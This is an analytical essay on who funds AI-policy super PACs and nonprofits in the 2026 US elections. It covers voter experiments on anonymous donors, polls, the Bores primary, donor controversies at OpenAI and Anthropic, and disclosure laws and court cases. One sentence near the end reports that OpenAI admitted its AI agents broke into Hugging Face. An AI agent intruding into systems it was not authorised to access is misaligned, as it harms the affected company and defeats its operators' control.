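In a second experiment, Wood gave 1,490 people six pairs of invented primary candidates and asked them to choose one from each pair. She randomly varied the candidates' policy, experience, fundraising and several other traits to estimate how much each trait changed a candidate's chances of being chosen.

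| Candidate's conduct | Compared with | Change in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Discouraged support from groups with anonymous donors | Having such support | +6.2 percentage points |
| Raised money for such a group before declaring | Having such support | +1 point, indistinguishable from zero |
| Posted a map of donors online | Merely complying with disclosure law | +2.6 points |
| Missed filing deadlines | Complying | −12 points |
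| Left contributions out of reports | Complying | −12 points |

Respondents preferred a candidate who turned away anonymous money, by about 7 points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans. This preference hardly weakened when they disagreed with the candidate on immigration or sex education. They penalized rule-breaking about twice as heavily as they rewarded turning away anonymous money.

Wood's experiment and the test of USA Forward's confession measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Wood's respondents were judging the candidate who benefited, while the confession could only have helped the candidate under attack. A viewer can distrust a group for hiding its donors and still believe what it says about Mike Erickson. Many voters don't connect a candidate with a group's advertisements, so they will rarely punish the candidate for the group's secrecy unless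 something makes the connection clear, as Wood's profiles did.

There is also some evidence from real elections. Wood cites her earlier research with Christian Grose, which found that incumbents lost support after random FEC audits revealed violations of campaign finance law. Because the audits were random, the result probably isn't explained by weak candidates attracting more scrutiny. But it may not apply to most of the undisclosed AI money, which appears to be legal.

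### Do the effects survive a real campaign?

An experiment with an invented candidate and a single advertisement is close to the best case for finding an effect, because participants know nothing else about the candidate. Wood set both of her experiments in primaries partly for this reason. She notes that in a general election, voters learn more from party labels than from campaign finance disclosure.

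Lesenyie's 2020 experiment used real advertisements about ballot measures, which makes it a better guide to issue advertising such as Build American AI's. He compared advertisements with no disclosure, with only the campaign's chosen name, and with the major donor's name. In three of the six cases, the campaign's name had the same effect as no disclosure, and in others it reduced support. Most of the time, people relied on the named donor's credibility. A campaign with an unpopular donor could therefore benefit from using a vague name, but the name did not reliably increase support by itself.

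In 2024 he made the test harder by having some of the 327 students read a newspaper editorial opposing the advertisement's position before they watched it. The editorial changed opinions on all three ballot measures. Naming a credible donor could move some people back toward the advertisement's position, but this effect was small and much less consistent than the editorial's. The students were mostly liberal and unusually well informed about politics, and the experiment did not test whether naming an unpopular donor would make the advertisement less persuasive.

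The sponsor may matter little in advertisements about presidential candidates. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 campaign, using real advertisements. Climate Advocacy Lab, summarizing their work, reports little evidence that the sponsor, message or audience much affected how far an advertisement changed opinions of a candidate. Viewers already had firm views of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Few people have firm views of a first-time candidate in a House primary, where the AI networks did most of their spending, so the earlier experiments may describe those races better than these do.

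Disclosure may also give voters information they could get elsewhere. For *Information at the Margin*, Primo (2013) surveyed 1,066 registered voters in Florida about a hypothetical ballot measure. Some voted on it at once, while others could first read news articles, a voter guide and advertisements. Adding disclosure information barely helped people identify which interest groups were on which side. The Institute for Justice, which litigates against disclosure laws, funded the survey. The result is plausible for groups that campaign openly, but it is less informative about sponsors trying to hide their involvement.

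Spending records can't show whether hiding donors makes a message more persuasive. Dowling and colleagues cite a count from the 2014 state elections in which 501(c)(4)s that hid their donors were on the winning side in 63 per cent of the races they entered, against just under half for all independent groups. But the groups that hid their donors may have backed candidates who were already likely to win. Denes, Scanlon and Schulz (2022), in *Disclosure in Democracy*, found that dark money favours competitive races and places where voters have less information, and that it arrives just before the election. An unfamiliar group name should work best under those conditions, so the people spending the money may well believe that it does.

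### Polls about AI money

Polls suggest a much larger penalty than the experiments do. In a 2026 Data for Progress poll covering three states, about three quarters of respondents said they would be less likely to support a candidate backed by an AI super PAC. A rival super PAC with an interest in the result commissioned the poll, which is a reason for caution. The form of the question is also a problem, regardless of who paid for the poll.

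"Less likely" is an easy way to express disapproval. Someone who already plans to vote for the other party can truthfully give that answer without changing her vote, and so can a loyal supporter who is now slightly less enthusiastic. The question also includes a fact that most voters would never learn, and respondents consider it in isolation, while on election day they would weigh it against party, abortion, rent and other concerns.

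Wood's second experiment gives a more realistic sense of scale because respondents had to choose between whole candidates. If anonymous backing lowers a primary candidate's support by 6.2 points among people who know about it, and one voter in five finds out, the overall loss is 6.2 × 0.2, or about 1.2 points. That could decide a close primary, but it is far less than three quarters of the electorate. AI money could provoke a stronger reaction than anonymous money in general, and a candidate's opponents can spend heavily to make sure more than a fifth of voters hear about it.

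Demand Progress (2025) similarly asked whether a member of Congress's support for a bill blocking state AI laws would "make you more likely or less likely to vote for them". Answers were much more scattered, with no option chosen by more than about a quarter of respondents. The two polls don't contradict each other, because opposing a bill is different from disliking a candidate's backers.

A POLITICO poll from May 2026 found broad scepticism about AI and cryptocurrency, the two industries behind some of the largest new super PACs (Doherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2026, *Poll*). It also came closer to a real choice by including hypothetical contests. Respondents were much less likely to choose a candidate whose backers wanted looser AI rules, according to the article text in Viral Trends Report's *Poll* (2026). But they were told what the backers wanted as well as where the money came from.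 Two thirds of respondents favoured strict regulation or broad principles for the industry, so many may have been rejecting the policy.

Before the New York primary, Public First and Leading the Future each gave Transformer a poll of voting intentions in the race. Public First's poll showed Bores ahead and Leading the Future's did not, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. A group that commissions several polls can release only the most favorable one.

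Bores's defeat is a poor test of whether voters punish candidates backed by AI money, because AI-funded networks spent on both sides. A voter who objected to both sides' spending had no obvious way to show it.

### Officials and journalists

Most AI policy advocacy is aimed at a smaller audience than a primary electorate. The people in these experiments were mainly voters, students and paid online participants, and their reaction to a 30-second attack ad is weak evidence of how a legislative aide would react to a policy paper. Policy advocacy may also involve no candidate to shield from blame, which would remove one of the main advantages of using an unknown group.

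The theory behind Lesenyie's experiments applies better. It comes from the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, who argued that a speaker persuades people when they think he is knowledgeable and shares their interests. A speaker whose interests conflict with theirs can still persuade them if he faces a penalty for lying or a serious risk that someone will check what he says.

Officials and journalists can check a group's claims with another expert, ask who funds it, and stop returning its calls if it misleads them. A vague name should therefore help a group less with them than with television viewers. But an aide may have no time to check the answer to a technical question, such as what a safety test can detect, and may trust an adviser who seems independent. Hiding a donor with a stake in the answer could matter more in that case than in an advertisement.

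Secrecy can also hurt a group's lobbying, which the advertising experiments do not measure. A legislator often wants to know who will be angry if a bill passes, and a group with unnamed donors can't credibly tell her. People with professional reasons to care about a sponsor sometimes act when they discover who it is. In California, for example, groups left a child safety coalition after learning that OpenAI was behind it.

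## Did secrecy help or hurt each side's credibility?

A policy group needs candidates to accept its help, officials to take its advice, donors to give again and reporters to believe its figures. Its credibility is its standing with these people, and election results are a poor measure of that standing.

Secrecy itself did less damage to either side's credibility than the commentary suggests, judging by how critics would have reacted if groups with hidden money had disclosed everything on the first day. If critics would have complained just as loudly, a group lost standing because of who its donors were, rather than because it hid them or was found out. Secrecy or its discovery was the problem where full disclosure would have left critics little to complain about.

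### Anthropic's money and Public First's apparent strength

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on the condition that it not be used in elections. For two months in early 2026, nobody mentioned that condition and people assumed the gift was campaign money, which probably helped the safety-aligned side.

Transformer, which revealed the condition in April, wrote that the ambiguity had "likely helped" the group. Public First looked like a credible counterweight to Leading the Future, and Anthropic was growing so fast that people expected many more millions to follow. The gift may also have attracted other donors, and it gave politicians who wanted stricter rules some reason to think they would be defended. A super PAC deters people by what they believe it can spend, so the network got some of the benefit of a large election budget without spending it.

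That account of deterrence is sensible, but it is Transformer's opinion. The outlet did not name any legislator who took a position, or any donor who gave money, because of the misunderstanding.

The hidden condition on Anthropic's $20 million also mattered less than it seemed to. Brad Carson had said that his group had raised nearly $50 million. If that was right and included Anthropic's money, about $30 million was unrestricted. Under the usual reading of the tax rules, the nonprofit had to keep its election spending below half of its budget, or about $25 million, even without the condition. The condition would have lowered that limit only if less than half of the total had been unrestricted.

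Public First's later finances undercut Transformer's conclusion that it might be "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger". By the autumn the nonprofit had passed at least $26.3 million to super PACs, and its announced fundraising had risen from nearly $50 million to more than $80 million in the months after the correction. The discovery did not visibly deter donors. It may have lost the group some trust among reporters, who had repeated an error that either party could have corrected with a phone call. Anthropic stated the restriction in the first paragraph of its next announcement, so it presumably saw some risk in leaving it out again.

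### Asking for transparency while hiding donors

Transformer called it ironic that Public First Action's website listed "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue while the group was sending money from unnamed people to super PACs. It added that the network's named donors came largely from the effective altruism and AI safety communities, which greatly value candour, and that Leading the Future's super PACs named all their donors. Of the AI-related 501(c)(4)s Transformer looked at, only Public First Action was funding super PACs at the time.

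Michael Cohen, who had given $500,000 to the Public First super PAC under his own name, replied that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". He is right that it is standard in Washington, and Transformer agreed that it is not uncommon. But the charge was inconsistency, and citing common practice is a poor answer from a group that wants AI companies held to a higher standard than is usual in their industry.

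Another defence is that the opponent was richer. The group's spokesman said it was working for safeguards "in an election that anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". This was a fair point in April, but it is weaker now because Public First Action's announced total plus Anthropic's second gift exceeds the $75.1 million that Leading the Future is known to have received. In any case, being outspent doesn't explain why the money has to be anonymous, unless some donors would have refused to give under their own names.

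Some of them might well have refused. Carson said that his group had received donations from employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). An OpenAI employee who funds opponents of a super PAC backed by the company's president has an obvious reason to want privacy, although at least one OpenAI employee gave openly. Donors may also fear the government. According to NBC News' *'Slap in the face'*, when Leading the Future was new, a White House official warned its donors to "think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world" and added that officials were "carefully monitoring who is involved". The official was annoyed that the super PAC would also help Democrats and that a former aide to Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, was helping to run it. The threat was aimed at industry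 donors, but it could worry safety donors too.

This is probably the best argument for Public First Action's secrecy, and the group did not make it to Transformer.

The remaining reply, which Transformer conceded, is that hiding a donor does a different kind of harm from hiding a dangerous technology. Openness about advanced AI lets the public judge risks that may extend to human extinction, while openness about campaign money helps prevent corruption. This distinction seems to answer a charge of outright hypocrisy, since a person can consistently believe that a laboratory should publish its safety tests and that a citizen may give privately. But it does less to restore trust. A legislator who can't see the group's donor list has to take its word that no donor profits from the rules it recommends, even though the group tells legislators not to take AI companies' word about safety.

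There is little evidence that Public First Action lost support because of its secrecy. By early July it had backed candidates in 11 races, and all of them except Alex Bores had won. Transformer argued that the secrecy weakened the group's favourite complaint, that Leading the Future was not honest about its aims. That is a fair criticism of the argument, but it does not show that anyone stopped taking the group seriously.

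### When the funder was already public

In an earlier case, funding drew criticism even though it had been on the public record from the start. In October 2023, the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon described how Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in government. Critics in the article worried that the fellows would draw Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing. They also worried about rules, such as licensing, that might suit the leading AI companies, with which Open Philanthropy had ties.

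Open Philanthropy had listed its grants to Horizon in its database. The article still read as an exposure of hidden influence because a database entry informs only people who look for it, and a visitor who met one of these fellows would see a congressional aide. If the fellows had announced their funder at every meeting, they would have removed the complaint about concealment, but people could still have objected to the influence a private foundation gains by paying for legislative staff.

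Technology companies' money drew the same suspicion, so this was not only a prejudice against one funder. In December 2023 Bordelon reported that companies including Google and Microsoft were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society.

Opponents of AI regulation have since made effective altruist funding a general argument against warnings about AI. They usually say that a wealthy movement pays for the research, the advocacy and the journalism, so the warnings express its ideology and officials should discount them. When Transformer asked Nathan Leamer of Build American AI about his own group's finances, he used a version of this argument and named the outlet's funders. Being linked to effective altruism is damaging partly because Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud,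 had been one of the movement's best-known donors.

Leamer could make this argument only because the funders and recipients had published the information. Nobody can make the same argument about Public First Action's unnamed donors. In that respect, disclosure hurt the people who disclosed. But open records also weaken the argument, because readers can see how much each funder gave and decide whether it matters.

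A bolder claim is that the public's alarm is itself bought. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The newsletter Obsolete described "conspiracy theories from the usual suspects" about why the message spread, and replied that no fake grassroots campaign could get over 100 million views on X in a day. That reply is a little too confident, because a view count can't show what made a post start spreading, but people who allege payment should provide evidence.

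No study has tested whether the effective altruist label changes officials' minds, so claims about its effect are opinion on both sides.

### Named donors as a target

Leading the Future had good reason to publicize its backers. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* compared it at its launch to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, which won almost all the races it entered in 2024 and probably persuaded other politicians to be more lenient toward the industry. The threat of similar spending is more effective when politicians know the money is real, and the names of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president made it believable.

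Leading the Future's opponents also used its donors' names against it. In April 2026 Tech Oversight Project (2026) and 13 other groups urged Democrats in Congress to disavow the super PAC's endorsement because "Trump's biggest backers in tech" funded the super PAC. One of the Democrats was Josh Gottheimer, whom Public First Action had praised in its own advertising. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign page backed by more than 50 grassroots organisations, asks politicians to pledge to refuse the super PAC's money and calls making it "toxic" the highest priority. The page opens by saying that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC, but the gifts came from people connected with the two companies, not from the companies themselves. Readers can correct this exaggeration by checking the same donor disclosures that made it possible.

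QuitGPT also lists as allegations the paid influencers, the Acutus news site and the "John Doomer" account. These did their damage when they were discovered. If the videos about China had carried the payer's name from the start, critics could still have disliked them but would have had nothing to expose. OpenAI's child safety coalition in California lost supporters in the same way.

A named donor has also hurt the credibility of safety-aligned groups. Campaign Legal Center includes both Anthropic and OpenAI in "Big AI", a small set of companies, executives and investors that it compares to the oil and drug industries. Public First's supporters see their network as the resistance to that industry, but this is harder to believe when its best-known donor is Anthropic, however promptly the network publishes its records.

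#### The contest over Alex Bores

Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district in October 2025, and the next month Leading the Future promised to stop him. According to Sledge, the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, 42 per cent of everything they spent in the primaries. Other counts come to about $23 million.

Voters had a reasonable chance of hearing where the attacks came from. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), a radio report from the week of the primary, attributed them to super PACs "tied to investors in ChatGPT maker OpenAI". The district covers central Manhattan and has the highest income per head in the country, so its voters probably follow political news more closely than most. Bores still lost, so if naming the donors weakened the attacks, it did not weaken them enough for him to win.

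He later told The Intercept that Leading the Future's spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A defeated candidate has an interest in believing this, but Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) made much the same observation. Micah Lasher, who beat him, had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, as Hashim and Irwin report.

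Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said that the super PAC Leading the Future entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that politicians don't particularly fear. Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* made a similar claim in its headline. Calvin is an opponent of the group, and its record at the time did not obviously support him. CNBC reported that of the 26 candidates it backed whose primaries were over by early July, 25 had won. But a group can build such a record by backing candidates who were already likely to win, so the record does not show that its endorsement was worth much.

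The amount of money spent may also explain the attention. A fight costing over $20 million would have made AI a bigger issue in New York no matter who paid for it.

### Washington's view of OpenAI

OpenAI has suffered more than anyone else from donations to the super PAC Leading the Future, although the company itself did not donate. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that people there regard the super PAC as "the real voice of OpenAI". He said that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what the super PAC wants, because the company's executives fund it. Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, wrote that as he understood it, the super PAC would not exist in its current form without Chris Lehane, and that Lehane could shut it down. Page invited corrections, but Obsolete, which collected both comments, notes that nobody offered any.

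An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon called it a mistake to equate the super PAC with the company's policy team, saying the two held "entirely opposite views on certain issues". The company's official denials were just as firm.

Kasten and Page made their comments on social media, and the newsletter that quotes them argues that OpenAI's executives use the super PAC to keep dirty tricks at a distance. No congressional aide has confirmed the account on the record, but it fits the way reporters wrote. In July, a month after OpenAI's public statement, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) still described super PACs "backed by OpenAI and a16z". Michigan Public's reference to investors in OpenAI was more accurate but probably left many listeners with the same impression.

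Most of this harm to OpenAI's credibility came from Greg Brockman's position as its president. His $25 million gift to a political group was public, and a gift that large from a company's president makes people wonder about the company. Secrecy made the harm harder to repair. If OpenAI's denial that it funded Build American AI is true, that group's secrecy is hurting the company, and the group could help by publishing its donor list. OpenAI's silence about Lehane's part in setting up the super PAC also gave readers some reason to wonder what else it had left out.

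### The autumn retreat

By autumn, Leading the Future was losing support among people it needed. In September, about 100 Democratic campaign staff signed an open letter urging party leaders to reject its money. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, wrote that association with the group had become "almost poisonous" to candidates. The group received no new donations between July and September. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to WIRED's reporting in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

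A widely copied story from the end of October said that the super PAC was "hemorrhaging donors" and quoted an anonymous Democratic fundraiser from Silicon Valley as saying, "They're trying to hide right now." Cedar News published it as *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026), under a staff byline and without crediting another publisher. The quotation deserves little weight because the story's original publisher has not been traced. The filings and the named donors' conduct are better evidence that something had gone wrong.

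| Explanation | Evidence for it | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Anger at a named donor | Brockman told staff the super PAC had become a distraction and stopped giving | Why Andreessen Horowitz also gave nothing after March |
| Partisan choices | Ron Conway, a Democratic donor, regretted his gift | Why the group also avoided close races |
| Dislike of AI and data centres | Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures | Why Brockman stopped as early as June |
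| Discovery of hidden facts | Reporting on Lehane and Brockman reportedly added to staff anger | Why donors with no tie to OpenAI held back |

The evidence about Brockman is the most direct. In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, which draws on internal messages, Lovely (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed the company's statement on political groups for employees on 1 June. Lovely also writes Obsolete, so the two are not independent sources. About ten days later, Brockman told staff that he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship" and would give no more for now. Employees had criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Stan cites, and in July some of them pooled more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a rival.

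Brockman's colleagues could object because they knew about the gift. If he had given the same money to a 501(c)(4), they might never have found out. The $25 million he withheld is therefore the largest documented cost of disclosure to either side, equal to a third of everything Leading the Future raised. His discomfort may have had other causes too, since in May he had said that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions.

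Discovery probably played some part in the staff backlash. Hashim and Irwin say that Transformer's reporting on Lehane and Brockman reportedly fed it. They work for Transformer, so they have an interest in thinking this, but it is plausible because employees who had heard that the super PAC was separate from their company then read that a senior colleague had helped to start it.

Public opinion explains more of what happened later, and a campaign would have faced the same voters whether its funding was open or secret. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centres and AI systems they never asked for. OpenAI's admission in July that its AI agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, made matters worse. Brockman had already stopped giving, so the incident cannot explain his decision,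 but it may well explain the super PAC's caution in the autumn. Hashim and Irwin also think Leading the Future's basic mistake was to bet against regulation that voters wanted.

The South Carolina Senate race suggests as much. Two super PACs in the network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, and one of them, Building the Future, had not named a single donor by election day. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", an attack that did not depend on knowing who the donors were. According to a *Fortune* tally that Stan cites, most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost, whether the money came from Leading the Future's named investors or Public First Action's unnamed donors. The usual midterm losses for the president's party may be enough to explain these results.

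## Should donors to AI advocacy be named?

OpenAI's staff could object to Greg Brockman's $25 million donation because the law required his name to be disclosed. The same kind of disclosure could show an AI company which of its engineers are funding a campaign to regulate it. Current federal rules serve neither privacy nor openness well, since they reveal who gave $201 to a super PAC but not who gave $20 million to the nonprofit that funds it.

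### The case for privacy

American law on disclosing supporters' names goes back to the civil rights era. Alabama ordered the NAACP, which campaigned against segregation, to hand over a list of its members in the state. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to enforce the order because members whose names had come out before had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. Although private people did the punishing, the Court still protected the list because they could do it only once the state had exposed the names. According to the summary in the Arizona Supreme Court's *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State* (2026), a state needs a "compelling" interest to demand such a list.

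*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) concerned donor lists that California had promised to keep secret. The state required charities that raised money there to give its attorney general their Schedule B forms, including donors' names. But the attorney general's office had wrongly classed about 1,800 of these forms as public, according to a court filing by the Thomas More Law Center, a charity that also sued. Anyone could open some 350,000 confidential documents by changing one digit in a web address.

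According to EPIC's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Becerra*, a federal appeals court sided with California in 2018 over the state's requirement that charities disclose their donors' names to it. In its Supreme Court brief, Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2021) argued that a state may compel disclosure only through a rule narrowly tailored to an overriding interest. The justices agreed that the rule must be narrowly tailored and struck the requirement down. California had collected names from every charity covered by the requirement but rarely used them to start an investigation.

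By then the Treasury had acted on a similar worry. Its 2020 rule stopped requiring 501(c)(4) groups to routinely report their donors' names to the IRS, which the Treasury said did not need the names to administer the tax and might leak them. The Treasury had first tried this in 2018 without asking for public comment, and a federal judge blocked it after Montana and New Jersey sued. Voters had never seen the names, but the rule removed a list that investigators could have checked for foreign or straw donors.

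### Do AI donors have reason to be afraid?

AI company staff who fund their employers' critics have the most obvious claim to privacy, and Brad Carson told CNBC that Public First Action has such donors. But no AI donor or group appears to have said publicly that fear of reprisal was the reason for secrecy. Public First Action gave Transformer no reason for withholding names beyond general policy. This is only weak evidence that donors don't fear reprisal, because those who do are unlikely to say so publicly.

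Other employees have given openly, and no published report describes an employer punishing any of them. At OpenAI, the staff put pressure on the president instead. A lone engineer at a less tolerant company could still have good reason to fear punishment.

Donors' fear of the government is better supported, though the White House official's warning in October 2025 was directed at Leading the Future's donors. Andreessen Horowitz, the largest of them, still gave again a few months later. Smaller donors may have been less confident. Outside AI, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that federal officials seemed to be subpoenaing sensitive data from left-leaning nonprofits. Keeping donors' names from the public gives them limited protection against officials who can subpoena such data.

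The closest AI parallel to Alabama's demand came from OpenAI, which subpoenaed The Midas Project, the small nonprofit behind Model Republic, and its director, Tyler Johnston. OpenAI asked for every source of funding, with dates and amounts, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. The Decoder reported that Jason Kwon of OpenAI said similar subpoenas to Encode were part of the company's lawsuit with Elon Musk and were meant to uncover conflicts of interest. A judge can narrow a subpoena, and there is no evidence that any donor was harmed, but people considering a donation to a critic of OpenAI now know that the company may ask for their names.

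Some donors fear violence. The Center for Arizona Policy's *Victory as Arizona Supreme Court Allows Prop 211 Challenge to Proceed* notes that the center's own case against a disclosure law was argued a day after the murder of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, and warns of private citizens "becoming targets". The attack on Sam Altman shows that the AI dispute carries this danger too. But Altman was famous regardless of his political donations, and disclosure adds the most risk for people who are otherwise unknown.

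### The case for naming

The Supreme Court upheld federal disclosure rules in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), reasoning that they help voters place a candidate politically, deter corruption and make other campaign laws enforceable. It allowed for an exemption where a group could show a reasonable probability that disclosure would lead to threats, harassment or reprisals. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Court freed corporations to spend on elections but also upheld disclosure, calling it "a less restrictive alternative to more comprehensive regulations of speech." The legal argument for unlimited AI money therefore rests partly on the assumption that voters can find out who provides it.

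Disclosure must have a substantial relation to a sufficiently important public interest, and *Bonta* added in 2021 that the rule must be narrowly tailored. Sponsors of a federal disclosure bill correctly point out that *Bonta* was not about campaign finance and left the earlier rulings standing. But a rule that covers many donors with no link to an election is easier to challenge than it was before *Bonta*.

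Campaign Legal Center extends the argument about voters' interest to AI. It argues that a few companies and investors with a great deal to gain are spending just as officials decide how to regulate them, and are drowning out everyone else. It cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their area. It wants rules that make money easier to trace, stricter separation between outside spenders and candidates, and an end to unlimited spending.

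Naming donors does little to reduce the amount of money. Most of the large gifts in Campaign Legal Center's $180 million total were already public, and the group says a real solution requires overturning the law that allows such gifts. Its argument for disclosure applies best to the money from unnamed donors that Public First Action sends to super PACs, and to Build American AI if its advertising is meant to influence votes.

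Defenders of privacy can reply that who pays for an argument about AI doesn't affect whether it is sound, and that naming donors mainly gives opponents something to attack. Nathan Leamer did attack Transformer's funders instead of disputing its figures. But voters and most legislators cannot check technical claims about AI themselves, so they have to consider who is making them. Secrecy also often hides a donor only from voters, since the donor can privately tell a politician whom to thank for a gift that helped him.

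The strongest argument for donor privacy is that an engineer cannot prove that her employer will retaliate until it has, and by then an exemption from disclosure is useless. Supporters of disclosure propose high reporting thresholds and exemptions that accept evidence of what happened to similar people. Thresholds are the better solution because a company or investor that gives millions usually has a large stake in the rules and little to fear from a boss, while an engineer who gives $5,000 usually has a small stake and more to fear. Voters would lose little of the information they need if the law named only large donors.

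### Six remedies and the 2026 cases

The table supposes that each remedy had been in force for the 2026 federal campaign, with state rules copied into federal law.

| Remedy | What it would have revealed | When | What would still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISCLOSE Act | Public First Action's unrestricted donors of $10,000 or more | By 18 February 2026 | Restricted gifts; advertising about policy alone |
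| Arizona's original source rule | People behind the $2 million given to Latino Victory Fund | June, once the advertisements passed the spending threshold | Donors who opted out; advertising about policy alone |
| California's sponsor and top funder rules | Leading the Future's name on Think Big's advertisements | When each advertisement ran | The people who fund a named sponsor; emails and websites |
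| Faster reporting of gifts | Public First Action's gift to Latino Victory Fund | Two days after it arrived | Public First Action's own donors |
| Reporting of sub-vendors | Firms paid through Lantern and Summit Ridge | In the reports that named those two companies | All donors; most contractors of nonprofits |
| Voluntary publication | Potentially any donor to any group | Whenever the group chose | Whatever it left out |

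### The DISCLOSE Act

Senator Sheldon Whitehouse introduced the current version of the DISCLOSE Act, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3991* (2026), on 4 March 2026, with no Republican sponsors. It has not become law. PolicySoup's bill tracker page, *DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026), still listed it in committee in August, and Congress Docket's *DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026) listed no action on the House version after it went to committee the day it was introduced. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

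Under the bill, a company, union, 501(c)(4) or super PAC that spends more than $10,000 on campaigning in a two-year cycle must file a statement within 24 hours, and another each time it spends a further $10,000. The statement must name everyone who gave the group $10,000 or more. If the group pays for all its campaigning from a separate account, it has to name only those who paid into that account.

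Gifts to other groups count as campaigning if the giver had reason to know that the recipient would spend $50,000 or more on campaigns within two years. This includes a nonprofit's gifts to its own super PACs. Public First Action began making large payments to its super PACs on 17 February, so its donors would have become public before the early March primaries. Its June gift to Latino Victory Fund would have become public within a day.

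The bill exempts a gift from disclosure if the donor has banned its use for campaigns in writing, and the recipient obeys and keeps the money in a separate account. If Public First Action met those conditions for Anthropic's gift, its statement would have named its unknown donors but left out Anthropic, the only one publicly known. The list would still have been informative, because reporters who noticed in February that Anthropic was missing might have asked about the restriction two months earlier than they did.

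Video advertisements would have to list only the sponsor's five largest direct funders, so a viewer of a Jobs and Democracy advertisement would see "Public First Action" and need to find that group's own statement to learn more.

The DISCLOSE Act would cover advertisements that promote or attack a candidate without asking for a vote, which might include Public First Action's praise of Josh Gottheimer in New Jersey. It would also cover influencers paid to promote a candidate, according to *Pappas, Whitehouse Reintroduce Updated DISCLOSE Act* (Office of Congressman Chris Pappas, 2026). It would not cover Build American AI's videos about China if they named no candidate.

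Donors could stay anonymous if they gave "specific and particular evidence" of serious threats, harassment or reprisals. Criticism and social ostracism would not count. An engineer who feared for her job might qualify, but her group would have to prove her case and reapply every four years. The FEC would have six months to write the rules for this exemption, but it cannot write them without a quorum. The duty to name donors would start on 1 January 2027 even if the FEC had not written the rules.

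### Arizona's original source law

Arizona voters approved Proposition 211, the Voters' Right to Know Act, in 2022 with 72 per cent in favour. It applies to groups that spend more than $50,000 on media in statewide campaigns or $25,000 in other campaigns. They must report the original source of contributions above $5,000, meaning the person or business that earned the money, and any intermediaries. Advertisements must name the top three original donors. Under such a rule, a super PAC that received money from Public First Action would also have to report where that money originally came from.

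Before a group uses donors' money for campaign media, it must tell them that it may do so and wait 21 days, unless they consent sooner. A donor who refuses keeps her privacy, and the group cannot spend her money on campaign media. This suits an AI company employee who wants to fund research or lobbying. It protects her better than the law's safety exemption, which requires a serious risk of physical harm and so would not cover the loss of a job.

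The Arizona Supreme Court noted that, "curiously", donors need to reveal where they got their money only if the group receiving it asks in writing, and that nothing expressly requires the group to ask. The tracing can therefore fail if the group prefers not to ask, and Latino Victory Fund might have had little wish to ask Public First Action about the source of its money.

Opponents of the law filed three lawsuits. Americans for Prosperity Foundation objects that the law could name people as supporters of advertisements they knew nothing about. The Institute for Free Speech argues that the law covers more people and more speech, for longer, than any earlier disclosure law. The notice to donors largely meets the Foundation's objection, though a group need not describe the advertisement it plans to run. A donor who agreed to fund campaigning on AI safeguards could still have her money spent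 on one of the network's advertisements that never mentioned AI.

On 29 June 2026 the Arizona Supreme Court rejected the claim that the law is unconstitutional in all cases, with three of the seven justices dissenting in part. It let the plaintiffs, two nonprofits and two anonymous donors, try to show that the law violates their own free speech rights. According to Campaign Legal Center's *Major Victory for Election Transparency as Arizona Disclosure Law is Upheld*, they must now prove that the threat of harassment would deter them from speaking. Campaign Legal Center helped write the law, and its account plays down this surviving claim. MacDonald-Evoy (2026), in *Arizona Supreme Court upholds dark money law*, put the claim in the headline.

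The Arizona Citizens Clean Elections Commission (2026) heard at its February meeting that the state's legislative leaders, who brought another of the lawsuits, had not won an injunction. A First Amendment challenge was still before a federal appeals court at the time. The law remains in force, but a federal version would face the same arguments.

### California's sponsor and funder names

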